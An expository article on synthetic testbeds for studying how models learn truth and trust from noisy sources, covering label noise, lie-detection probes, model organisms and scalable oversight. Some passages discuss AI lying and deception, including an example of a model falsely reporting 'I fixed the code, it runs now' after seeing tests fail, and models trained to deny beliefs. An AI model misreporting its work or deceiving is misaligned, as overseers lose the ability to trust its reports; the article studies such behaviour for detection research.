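# Synthetic testbeds for studying how models learn trust and truthfulness

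## What a synthetic testbed is and what it is for

In machine learning, a synthetic testbed consists of an artificial world whose facts a researcher fixes in advance, artificial sources that report those facts with errors the researcher chooses, a model that learns from the reports, and tests of the model. Researchers build testbeds to study what a model learns when some of its training data is false. They want to know when the model learns the truth, when it copies its sources, and how it comes to follow one source rather than another.

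Models learn from labels, and labels are sometimes wrong. A label is the answer that the training data attaches to a question, such as "spam" for an email or "correct" for a proof. Suppose that raters mark ten thousand solutions to arithmetic problems and get one in ten wrong. A model trained on their marks might learn arithmetic and ignore the errors. Or it might learn the raters' habits, such as passing any solution that looks long and neat. If the data shows who marked what, it might learn that one rater is careful and another is not. All of these models give much the same answers wherever the raters were right, so a researcher can only tell them apart on the questions the raters got wrong. To find those questions, she needs a more reliable source of correct answers than the raters, and with real data she rarely has one. Real text also mixes truth with style, topic and frequency, as Ravfogel,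 Yehudai and colleagues argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025).

Better authorities become scarcer as models take on harder work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026 and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Human readers have to check the rest.

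### Truth, trust and honesty

Ground truth is the answer that the generator (the program that writes the data) defines as correct, whether or not the model sees it. A source is anything that issues statements or labels, such as a rater, a website or a fictional informant. Its reliability is the fraction of its statements that match the ground truth, so a source that makes 80 correct statements out of 100 has a reliability of 0.8.

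A model's trust in a source is how far the source's statements change the model's answers. One way to measure it is to ask the same question with and without the source's statement. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.3 without the source's endorsement and 0.7 with it, the endorsement has raised the probability by 0.4. Trust can go wrong because the model misjudges how reliable the source is, or because it judges correctly but doesn't use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony, credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these failures. The study's own fictional informants have identical records, so a difference in how much a model trusts them cannot come from their records.

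There is good evidence that models fail to use what they can detect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six language models read discussions in which several sources disagreed and one backed its claim with fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably spotted such fabrications in isolation but treated them as valid in the discussions. They endorsed the source even where their own written reasoning had flagged the problem.

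Truthfulness is how often a model's answers match the ground truth. Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar distinction and argues that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, when most of them measure whether the model's beliefs are accurate. A model that learned all its geography from one faulty atlas can give wrong answers honestly, and it might state the truth by accident while trying to deceive someone.

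*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest that the research group Cadenza Labs ran with Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric in the summer of 2026, provides a usable definition of lying. A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and its belief is the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for contest datasets, gives the example of a model that writes "I fixed the code, it runs now" after seeing the tests fail.

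EleutherAI, a research group that competed in the contest, objects that this definition omits the intention to make someone believe the falsehood. Under the definition, a person who says "great weather today" in heavy rain is lying, and so is a model that says it will give a false answer as an exercise and then gives one. The objection is fair, but it matters less in a small testbed than in conversation, because a tiny model that completes four-word strings has no listener to mislead. Its beliefs may also be hard to separate from its outputs. Truthfulness is easier to score in such a testbed, since the correct answers are already known from the generator.

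### How a model learns, and how researchers read it

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training from scratch begins with random weights, so the model learns everything it knows about the testbed's world from the experiment's data. Fine-tuning begins with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and adjusts its weights further on a smaller set of examples.

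In both cases the adjustments are usually chosen to reduce cross-entropy loss. For a single label the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that label, and training lowers the average over all labels, true and false alike. Suppose 20% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random. A model that always puts 0.8 on the true answer has an average loss of about 0.72 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A model that always puts 0.99 on the true answer has a higher average loss, about 1.34 bits, because its loss on each wrong label is much larger. If a model cannot predict which labels are wrong, it gets the lowest loss by reproducing the frequencies in its data. The score such a model would get on a test is the null value. Here the null value is a probability of 0.8 on the true answer, and observing it gives a researcher no evidence that the model can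 distinguish good labels from bad ones.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its activations as well as its answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from question to answer, with a long list for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from those numbers. It multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. EleutherAI built most of its probes by subtracting one average of activations from another. For the probe in its final entry, it used cases from the organisers' development data in which a model was told to lie. The team averaged the activations for cases where the model lied, then subtracted the average for cases where it stayed honest despite the instruction. The difference is a direction, and the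 further a new answer's activations point along it, the higher the probe's score for lying.

A common score for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector with a badly placed threshold can still do well. On one of the contest's datasets, a baseline detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.961, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.821. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested fell below 0.5 on at least one dataset unlike those used to build them.

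### The parts of a testbed

A testbed has a world, sources, errors, marks, a level of difficulty, a model and tests. Ravfogel and colleagues built one small enough to illustrate nearly all of these.

Its world is a list of subjects, each with exactly one correct attribute, much as a country has one capital. A world can also have more structure. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), the world is a network of entities joined by arrows, and a claim that relates one entity to another is true exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. A program can check this immediately, and it can also check whether a given set of evidence contains the whole path. The designers can therefore distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the evidence supports it.

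Each training example in the testbed of Ravfogel and colleagues is a string of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, the generator gives both subjects their correct attributes; otherwise, it draws both attributes at random from the full list. Each string therefore resembles a short text by an unnamed speaker who is either reliable throughout or guessing throughout. Other testbeds make the sources explicit. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes miniature internets, generated by a language model, in which every website has a set credibility, political bias and style.

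The guesses are random errors, because nobody could predict the wrong attribute from the subject. Coherent errors follow one consistent rule, which a model could learn. For example, a source that always named the capital of the country next door would make coherent errors.

Marks are the visible features of a statement that hint at whether it is true. A testbed's signal separation is how much these marks reveal. Style can be a mark. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, uses invented documents in the style of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan. Corroboration can also be a mark. In *The Synthetic Web*, several independent articles support each true claim, while a planted falsehood typically appears in only one.

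In the four-token world, the only mark on the second attribute is the first. If the first is wrong for its subject, the second is a guess as well. For a model that has memorised the facts, this clue has a value that the designer can calculate. When the list of attributes is very long, a model that works out the coin toss from the first pair and applies it to the second lowers its loss on the last token by

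H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

Learning whether a string is true provides one bit of information when half the strings are true, about 0.72 bits when 80% are, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The designer therefore knows before training how much a model can gain from tracking truth.

Difficulty covers the share of wrong labels, how hard the true rule is to learn, and how much trusted data (labels known to be right) the model receives alongside untrusted data, whose labels may be wrong. The main experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues use 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of strings true. Their model is a small version of the transformers used in current language models, with one to three layers. To test it, they measure the probability it gives to the correct second attribute after a false first pair, and they fit probes to separate true strings from false ones. They train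 and score the probes on equal numbers of true and false strings. On the original mix, a probe that called every string true would be right 99% of the time.

### Four levels of realism

The simplest testbeds use a model that a researcher can solve on paper. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer in which each token has its own coordinate and each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position. Under these assumptions, they can derive the weights that a few steps of training produce and prove that the resulting activations separate true strings from false ones. The researcher has complete control over such a testbed, but the results may depend on some of the simplifying assumptions.

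A small transformer trained from scratch removes many of these simplifications. Training now determines how the model represents each token and where it attends. The researcher still controls every training example and can read every weight, but she can no longer prove what the model will learn. She has to train it several times from different random starts and measure the results. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate why the added realism matters. Their simplified model represents true and false strings differently even when every training string is true. When they also let training adjust the attention, still using only true strings, attention quickly settled on the current token. The model then stopped using the first pair and could not handle false strings.

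A fine-tuned pretrained model comes with ordinary language, knowledge of the world and, in recent models, reasoning written out before the answer, but the researcher doesn't know what was in the model to begin with. This matters most for model organisms, which are pretrained models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to have a known trait so that they can test methods for finding it. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex, and that it isn't lying in either case. They examined seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

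Their remedy was to train 13 organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the final answer denies it. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues concede that this is circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies already means detecting the lie, so this method can only produce liars that somebody can catch in at least one setting.

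A researcher who studies a deployed model is studying a real system, but controls little beyond the questions. The company that trained the model may disclose neither the training data nor the weights, and the researcher can know the correct answer only where someone has already established it. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* presents TruthSeekingGym, a toolkit that can query commercial models through their public interfaces. Some of its questions have no known answers, so it needs substitutes for ground truth. One checks whether the model's earlier opinions predict how its opinions will change. If they do, that suggests bias, because someone who weighs evidence well cannot foresee which way the next piece will push them. Another checks whether the model's answers to some questions help predict its answers to others. Neither substitute can establish truth, since a model may be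 consistently wrong.

Some designs combine levels. *The Synthetic Web* and *The SMeL Test* put existing models into invented worlds, so researchers know what is true in those worlds but not everything the models were trained on. To limit the effect of that earlier training, *The Synthetic Web* tests its questions on GPT-5 without access to the invented web and removes those it could answer from memory. Researchers disagree about transfer, meaning whether findings carry over from one level to the next.

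### When a testbed is the wrong tool

A testbed cannot measure the quantities it takes as inputs. To find out how often a group of raters errs, or how often a particular commercial model lies, researchers have to measure the raters or the model. Similarly, a transformer trained from scratch has learned nothing about *The New York Times*, so an experiment on how today's models weigh newspapers against forums has to use today's models.

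Other questions have no ground truth that a generator could store. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* compares natural and spiritual explanations of the same event, and the task does not define which causes are true or false. If an informant's record counts for less on spiritual claims than on natural ones, the study treats the difference as a measure of how widely the record is applied, not as a mistake. A designer could choose an answer to count as correct, but the score would then measure agreement with the designer.

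A model can also deceive without making a false statement. EleutherAI warns that in long tasks a model may mislead through omission or slanted reporting. A generator that writes one claim at a time produces no such examples, so a detector that does well on its output has not been tested on this kind of deception.

The case for a testbed is strongest when researchers have no real system to study. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no examples of highly capable models with aims their makers did not intend, which may be the systems that worry them most. To try a lie detector on such a model, they have to build a stand-in.

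## Building a world in which the truth is known

The designer of a testbed decides what is true in it, for example that an invented person is a baker or that an invented symbol means addition. Some choices make better experiments than others, because the designer has to be able to distinguish a model that has learned the truth from one that has done something easier. Whether she can depends on three properties of the invented world.

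One design choice is whether a program can compute the truth. If the correct answers follow a rule, the designer can test the model on questions that were not in its training data, and a model that has learned the rule will get them right. If the answers are only a list, the designer can look them up, but no model can work out an entry missing from its training data.

Another question is whether the model could have learned the truth before the experiment starts. If a pretrained model may have learned the fact from internet text, a correct answer would not show how it weighed the experiment's sources.

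The last consideration is whether the truth differs from the most frequent answer. If nearly every statement in the data is correct, a model that always gives the most frequent answer will look truthful.

| World | Can a program compute the truth? | Could a pretrained model know it already? | Can truth differ from frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes, for any numbers | Yes for ordinary arithmetic, no for invented operators | Yes, if the designer sets how often each answer appears |
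| Arbitrary subject-attribute pairs | Only by looking it up | No, if the pairs are new | Yes, but in simple versions the true answer is also the commonest |
| Invented people | Only by looking it up | No, if the people are new | Yes, if false statements outnumber true ones |
| Graphs of linked claims | Usually, though exact probabilities can be slow to compute in a large graph | No, if the claims are abstract or invented | Yes, since sources can repeat a false claim often |

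### Rules, lists, people and graphs

Arithmetic suits experiments on whether a model learns a rule despite wrong examples. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used mathematics problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct solutions are no more common than wrong ones. But if the errors follow no rule, the correct answers are the only ones a model can learn to compute, and it may favour them for that reason alone. To rule this out, the designer has to supply false answers that follow a rule of about the same difficulty.

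Arbitrary pairs avoid that problem because no attribute fits a subject better than any other, but they make truth hard to separate from frequency. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their four-token world amounts to the attribute that appears most often with a subject. A model that had only learned to detect unusual pairings would therefore look like one that detects false statements.

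A dataset of invented people is a list of facts written in ordinary language, so researchers can use it with pretrained models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses invented people because nobody can search internet training data well enough to tell whether a model has already seen a question in some form. For example, a model that correctly answers whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year may have combined his birth year with the fact that the year is even, or it may have seen the question before. The paper's main dataset describes 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The generator picks all of these at random except the place of work, which follows from the employer.

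The universities and companies in that dataset are real, so a pretrained model may already associate, for example, graduates of famous universities with jobs at famous companies. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) removes most such clues by replacing the names of universities, companies and birthplaces with random words. Its dataset has 1,000 people with two biographies that contradict each other on one point, and 1,000 people with no contradiction. The paper studies where a model stores conflicting facts, so neither biography in a pair is the true one. A designer who uses this dataset to study truthfulness has to choose which biography is true.

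The researcher also has to make sure the model can retrieve what it has learned. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half. The models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and over 96% when trained on five differently worded biographies per person with the sentences in shuffled order. The direction of the question also mattered. Models that had read "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996" could almost never name the person born on that date. In a testbed with only one plain statement per fact, a model might therefore seem to distrust a source when it cannot recall what the source stated.

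In a graph of linked claims, such as the network of entities and arrows described earlier, the truth of one claim depends on others, which gives a model an extra way to catch errors. A false occupation in a list contradicts only other reports about the same person, while a false arrow in a network may imply further claims that conflict with good evidence elsewhere. Graphs are therefore the natural choice for testing whether a model checks its sources against each other. They are a poor choice for isolating its trust in a single source, because every answer also depends on how well the model reasons.

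### A running example: the town

Suppose a generator creates a town of 1,000 people and assigns each person one of ten occupations at random. Two sources each describe every person once. Source A gives the right occupation for 90% of the people and source B for 60%. When either source is wrong, it gives one of the other nine occupations at random. This town is an invented example, not a published experiment.

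If the sources make their mistakes independently, both will be right for about 540 people, only A for about 360, only B for about 60, and neither for about 40. When the two sources agree, they are almost certainly right, because they will name the same wrong occupation for only about four people. They disagree about roughly 456 people, and A is right for 79% of those. A model that always follows A is right for 90% of the town, while a model that picks a source at random for each person is right for 75%.

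Each source makes one statement about each person, so frequency doesn't help to settle a disagreement. The designer can make B's answers the most common, even though B is less reliable, by copying each of B's statements into three documents and leaving each of A's in one. A model that repeats the most common answer is then correct for 60% of the town, compared with 90% for a model that follows A.

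The town has a flaw in that nothing in the original 2,000 statements shows that A is the better source. All ten occupations are equally common and the disagreements between A and B are symmetric, so swapping the two sources' names would leave the expected statistics unchanged. No model, however capable, could learn to prefer A from these statements alone. The designer has to add evidence, such as a third source that agrees with A more often than with B, or confirmed occupations for some of the people.

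### An early design: equations by truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn that a source is generally truthful and apply this to subjects it has never seen that source discuss. Their testbed uses arithmetic with invented operators. Each training example is an equation preceded by a label identifying its source, which the paper calls an agent.

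Each operator has two fixed readings, one true and one false. For one operator, the true reading adds the first digit of *x* + 4 to the first digit of 2*y*. The false reading adds the last digit of 2*y* to the first two digits of *x*. If *x* is 57 and *y* is 68, the true answer is 6 + 1 = 7 and the false answer is 6 + 57 = 63. The researchers made the two readings similarly complex so that the model would learn both at about the same time.

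A source that is truthful on an operator uses the true reading with probability above 0.8, while an untruthful source uses it with probability below 0.2. The model is a four-layer transformer trained from scratch for 20,000 steps to predict the next token.

The main test has seven sources and four operators. Sources A and B are truthful on all four operators, and C is untruthful on all four. Sources D, E, F and G appear in training with only three operators. D is untruthful on all three, G is truthful on all three, and E and F fall in between. The model then has to complete equations by these four sources with the fourth operator. It has seen A and B use that operator truthfully and C use it untruthfully, but it has no direct evidence of how D or G would use it, so it can only go by which of the other sources they resemble.

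In a comparison world, no source is consistent. A, B and C are each truthful on two of the four operators, so G's record of truthfulness on three operators matches none of theirs.

The researchers ran each version four times with different operator definitions. When the data included the consistent sources, the model gave the true answer a higher probability the more truthful the source was. It extended G's truthful record and D's untruthful one to the new operator with little variation between runs, while the results for E and F varied more. In the comparison world, the model still settled on a reading in each run, but the reading varied, with the probability of the true answer close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others.

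A second experiment used linear probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. There were four sources and between 8 and 20 operators, and each reading added a different constant to *x* + *y*. The researchers fitted the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half, so that it could not succeed by memorising which source was truthful on which operator. In one version, two sources were truthful on every operator and the other two on none. In the other, each source was truthful on a different quarter of the operators. The probes had higher F1 scores in the first version at every number of operators. The F1 score combines how many of the true answers a probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts one.

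The second version removes the group of truthful sources, but it also lowers the share of equations that are true. In the first version, half the sources are truthful on any given operator, so about half the equations are true. In the second, one source in four is truthful on any given operator, and about 30% of the equations are true if the reliabilities average 0.9 and 0.1. F1 depends on how common true answers are, so some of the gap may come from this lower share rather than from the missing group.

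Joshi and colleagues also examined how the model chose between readings. Using equations with the fourth operator, they trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer's activations and another to read the false answer. For the untruthful source D, the probes recovered the true answer with 93% accuracy and the false answer with 96%. For the truthful source G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached only 24% to 48%. They conclude that the model computes both answers and then picks one to suit the source. The probes show that both answers are present, but testing whether the model picks between them would require changing the activations and checking whether its answer also changes.

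### The persona explanation

These results support Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis. A persona is a group of sources with shared features, such as the formal style and citations of *Wikipedia* and *Science*. If a model learns that such sources tend to be truthful, it can treat *Wikipedia* as accurate on a subject that only *Science* covered in its training data. A model could then learn to tell truth from falsehood without checking any claims, as long as truthful sources resemble each other.

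The researchers looked for the same behaviour in Alpaca, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activations on the question predicted, with an F1 of about 65%, whether the answer would be truthful. After the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, an automatic judge rated 74% of its answers to the others truthful, up from 39%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Since the two sets of questions have no facts in common, the researchers argue that the training must have moved the model towards a truthful or an untruthful persona.

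The evidence for the upward shift is weaker than it appears from these figures. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers point out that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve its score by learning to say it. The downward shift replicated better, with truthfulness falling to 31% on the second set.

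The word "truthful" is also problematic in the arithmetic world. Both readings of an operator are arbitrary rules of similar complexity, and in the version with two truthful and two untruthful sources, each reading has equal support. The researchers could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" and trained the same model on the same equations. The experiment is good evidence that a model groups sources that agree and carries a source's habits over to a new subject, but it can't show whether a model favors the truth as such. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that real truths may be simpler or more complex than falsehoods and that real truthful sources don't agree on everything.

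Another limitation they list is that every equation begins with a token identifying its source, whereas a language model often has to infer who is speaking from the text. In 2025, Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by using four-token strings that don't identify the speaker.

### Matching a generator to real data

All of these worlds contain numbers that a designer chose, and results may depend on them. Calibration means setting these numbers to match measurements of real data.

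Ravfogel and colleagues partly checked their world's assumption that false statements occur together, using MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators judged whether each event mentioned had really happened. Among the mentions with certain judgements, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. One false mention therefore raises the probability that another in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%. In the four-token world at its main setting, a false first attribute raises the probability that the second is false from about 1% to nearly 100%. The news data therefore supports the assumption that false statements cluster, but not as strongly as they do in the four-token world. The annotations may also be the wrong measure, because they concern whether an event took place,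 and a journalist who accurately reports that a strike never happened has not written anything false.

Calibrating reliability is harder still. To base A's 90% reliability and B's 60% on real sources, the designer would need the correct answers to the questions those sources address, which real data usually lacks. She can measure how often two sources agree without knowing which is right, but that doesn't determine how reliable each one is. A and B agree on about 54% of the facts about the town, and so would two equally good sources that were each right about 73% of the time. She can instead vary the reliability she cannot measure and see whether the result changes. If a model learns to follow A whether A's reliability is 0.75 or 0.95, the exact figure matters little.

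Even with sensible numbers, an artificial world can differ from real data in ways its designers did not consider. Pham and colleagues repeated their experiment with conflicting statements about real subjects and tried to switch the models' answers from one fact to the other by replacing activations. In one model, OPT-2.7B, their best success rate was 67% on the invented biographies and 30% on the real subjects. They also found that attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) specialised in one of two competing facts far more often when the conflict was synthetic.

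The most ambitious plan for calibration comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check. In synthetic scalable oversight, proposed in 2026, researchers build large artificial graphs of claims, train very small agents to work in them, and compare ways of rewarding the agents. The generator fixes the answers in advance, so the graphs can be far larger than any problem whose answers people could check.

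Their worked example is mathematics. Each theorem in the graph is true or false, and the agents cannot see which. Links record how much a proof of one statement would help prove another. An agent can attempt a proof, conjecture a new statement, or estimate whether a statement is true, and the generator simulates the result. The agents need no language, so their neural networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors. The researchers could therefore search about 4,000 reward schemes automatically. They found one under which agents proved or disproved the target theorems more efficiently than under any of the researchers' hand-designed schemes.

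That scheme depends on a realistic distribution of graphs, which the researchers consider both the most important part of the method and the hardest. They note that a debate method might do very well where arguments cluster tightly and very badly where they don't. They suggest taking statistics from mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, but its contributors leave out second proofs of the same result and theorems of no interest. A generator fitted to mathlib alone would therefore produce too few useless theorems, making a scheme that rewarded agents for proving anything at all look better than it should. Language models could supply a less selective sample if researchers asked them to list many relevant statements and the links between them, but this would cost more.

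The proposal's planned version for debates defines the ground truth as the conclusion that a judge would reach after seeing every possible argument. This definition is convenient because the designer can calculate that conclusion from the graph. But if the judge has a prejudice that no argument would shift, the prejudice becomes part of the ground truth, and a debate that reproduces it gets full marks.

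The researchers propose testing the approach by putting the trained agents in charge of real language models, which would do the proving and conjecturing that the generator had simulated. They consider this the ultimate test of whether a synthetic world is accurate, but have not yet tried it for mathematics.

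## Choosing how the labels go wrong

When source B is wrong about someone in the invented town, it names one of the other nine occupations at random. The designer could instead have B confuse bakers with teachers, or be wrong only about people on certain streets. Even if B is right about 60% of the town in every version, a model trained on its statements might learn the truth in one version and B's mistakes in another.

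### Four kinds of error

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of error by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. Uniform errors are equally likely on every question and are spread evenly across the wrong answers. With class-dependent errors, the probability depends only on the true answer, so B might be wrong about nurses more often than about teachers. With instance-dependent errors, it depends on the question itself, so B might be wrong more often about people with unusual names.

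A transition matrix describes class-dependent errors. Each row is a true answer, each column is a reported answer, and each entry is the probability of that report. For a smaller town with three occupations, B's matrix might be:

| True occupation | B reports baker | B reports teacher | B reports nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Nurse | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

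Coherent errors, which follow one learnable rule, overlap with these three kinds. For example, a source that calls every baker a teacher makes coherent, class-dependent errors, while one that gives everyone in an odd-numbered house their next-door neighbour's occupation makes coherent, instance-dependent errors.

Researchers also state error rates in two ways, as the share of labels that are wrong or as the share that are redrawn at random. In one common method, the generator picks a share *p* of the labels and redraws each from all *C* possible answers. Some of the redrawn labels are correct by luck, so the share of wrong labels is only (*C* − 1)*p*/*C*, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Redrawing 40% of the town's occupations makes 36% of all its occupations wrong. Two experiments with "40% noise" may therefore have different shares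 of wrong labels.

### When the truth stays the most frequent answer

Suppose a question has *K* possible answers, and a source answers it many times, with probability *e* of being wrong each time. If the errors are uniform, the true answer makes up 1 − *e* of the statements and each wrong answer makes up *e*/(*K* − 1). The truth is the most frequent answer as long as

1 − *e* > *e*/(*K* − 1).

Multiplying both sides by *K* − 1 and collecting the terms in *e* gives

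*e* < (*K* − 1)/*K*.

With ten occupations and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the correct occupation is the most common answer as long as fewer than 90% of the statements are wrong. If every error names the same wrong occupation, the limit drops to 50%.

Suppose B were right only 30% of the time. With random errors, each wrong occupation would account for about 7.8% of B's statements about a person (70% divided by nine), so the correct occupation would appear almost four times as often as any wrong one. With one false rule, a single wrong occupation would account for 70%.

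For class-dependent errors, the designer has to check each row of the matrix. If the three occupations are equally common, the smaller town's B is wrong 37% of the time overall, and its most frequent label is correct for bakers and teachers. But B labels nurses as bakers more often than as nurses, so a model that learned the most frequent answer would be wrong about every nurse.

Cross-entropy trains a model to match label frequencies, so the model can rank the truth first and still give it a low probability, about 0.30 for the less reliable B with random errors. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that the same is true of all strictly proper losses, which include cross-entropy.

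Ghosh and colleagues studied losses that avoid this. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all *K* possible labels always add up to the same number. One example is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the label. Under uniform errors, a symmetric loss averaged over noisy labels equals a constant plus

(1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1)) × (the average loss on correct labels).

When the multiplier is positive, the model that does best on the noisy labels also does best on correct ones. The multiplier is positive exactly when *e* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. It equals the probability of the true answer minus the probability of each wrong answer, which is 0.30 − 0.078 = 0.22 for the less reliable B. For class-dependent errors, the proof needs stronger assumptions, including that some model can reach zero loss on correct labels. Recent work such as *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions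 for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still assumes that clean labels dominate.

Ordinary networks can learn even when the share of wrong labels is close to the threshold. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of images of the ten handwritten digits. They added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, so about 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the 90% threshold. Their best network classified 91% of test images correctly. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they gradually shifted the errors towards one wrong digit. The networks performed about as well as they did with uniform errors until that digit was about as common as the right one.

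The threshold does not measure how much data a model needs to detect that the correct label is more common than any other. To reach 90% accuracy, the MNIST networks needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

The networks could also combine evidence from many similar images. A model cannot do this in the town, because the generator assigns occupations at random, so one person's occupation gives no evidence about another's. For the threshold to apply there, B has to describe each person several times, with a new random draw each time. If the generator draws one random error and copies it into ten documents, the wrong answer about that person is as consistent as one produced by a false rule.

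### The experiment on imitable errors

When a question has only two possible answers, there is only one way to be wrong, so both thresholds are one half. Any difference between the effects of random and coherent errors must then have a cause other than the thresholds. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) looked for such a cause in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* on the structure of label errors.

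"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a paper from OpenAI, tested whether a strong model (the student) can outperform the weaker model (the supervisor) that provides its training labels. The researchers meant this as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. In the main experiments, the label errors were whatever mistakes small language models happened to make, but in the appendix the researchers constructed the errors themselves.

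The researchers used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, converted to a task with two possible labels. A medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each question into a list of activations. Each supervisor was a linear probe that could read only the first *k* activations. The researchers trained the supervisors on correct labels for 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000. They then trained students, also linear probes, on those labels. If a student could read at least as many activations as its supervisor, it could imitate the supervisor perfectly by ignoring any extra ones.

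With these imitable errors, the students were not substantially more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels on test questions much more often than those labels were correct, so they had learned many of the mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which the researchers attribute to the limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

To create errors that no student could imitate, the researchers randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. A student cannot predict random flips, so its expected agreement with such labels on new questions cannot exceed the labels' accuracy.

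One experiment tested partly imitable errors by randomly flipping various shares of the labels from a supervisor that read 300 activations. Students that could read every activation came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. They filtered out the random flips but not the supervisor's own mistakes.

An idealised example makes the pattern clearer. Suppose that 70% of the labels are correct in each case, and that a student learns everything predictable about the labels and nothing else. These are calculated values, not measurements:

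| Errors in the labels | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully imitable | 70% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 70% |
| Partly imitable: a supervisor that is right 85% of the time, with 21% of its labels flipped | 85% | 79% |

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

The training loss explains the difference. With 30% of the labels wrong at random, even a model that knows every correct answer cannot get its average loss below 0.88 bits per label. When the same share of labels is wrong but the errors are fully predictable, a model that also learns where the supervisor goes wrong can reduce its loss to zero. Imitating the supervisor's mistakes therefore lowers the loss only when they are predictable.

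The truth needs a majority within every group of questions that the model can tell apart. Suppose that B follows a false rule in 40% of its statements. If B decides at random each time whether to use the rule, the truth leads by 60% to 40% for every person. If B instead always uses the rule for people on certain streets, its statements about those people are always wrong. The truth still has a majority in the town as a whole, but a model that can see addresses can learn to follow the rule on those streets. In most of Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors, models trained from scratch did not filter the errors out.

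Burns and colleagues also compared six equally accurate sets of labels for ordinary language tasks. One set came from a weak model. They made the other five by flipping correct labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on those where a strong model was least confident, or on those it got right with most confidence. They scored each student by the share of the performance gap it closed between its supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct labels, and the scores varied widely.

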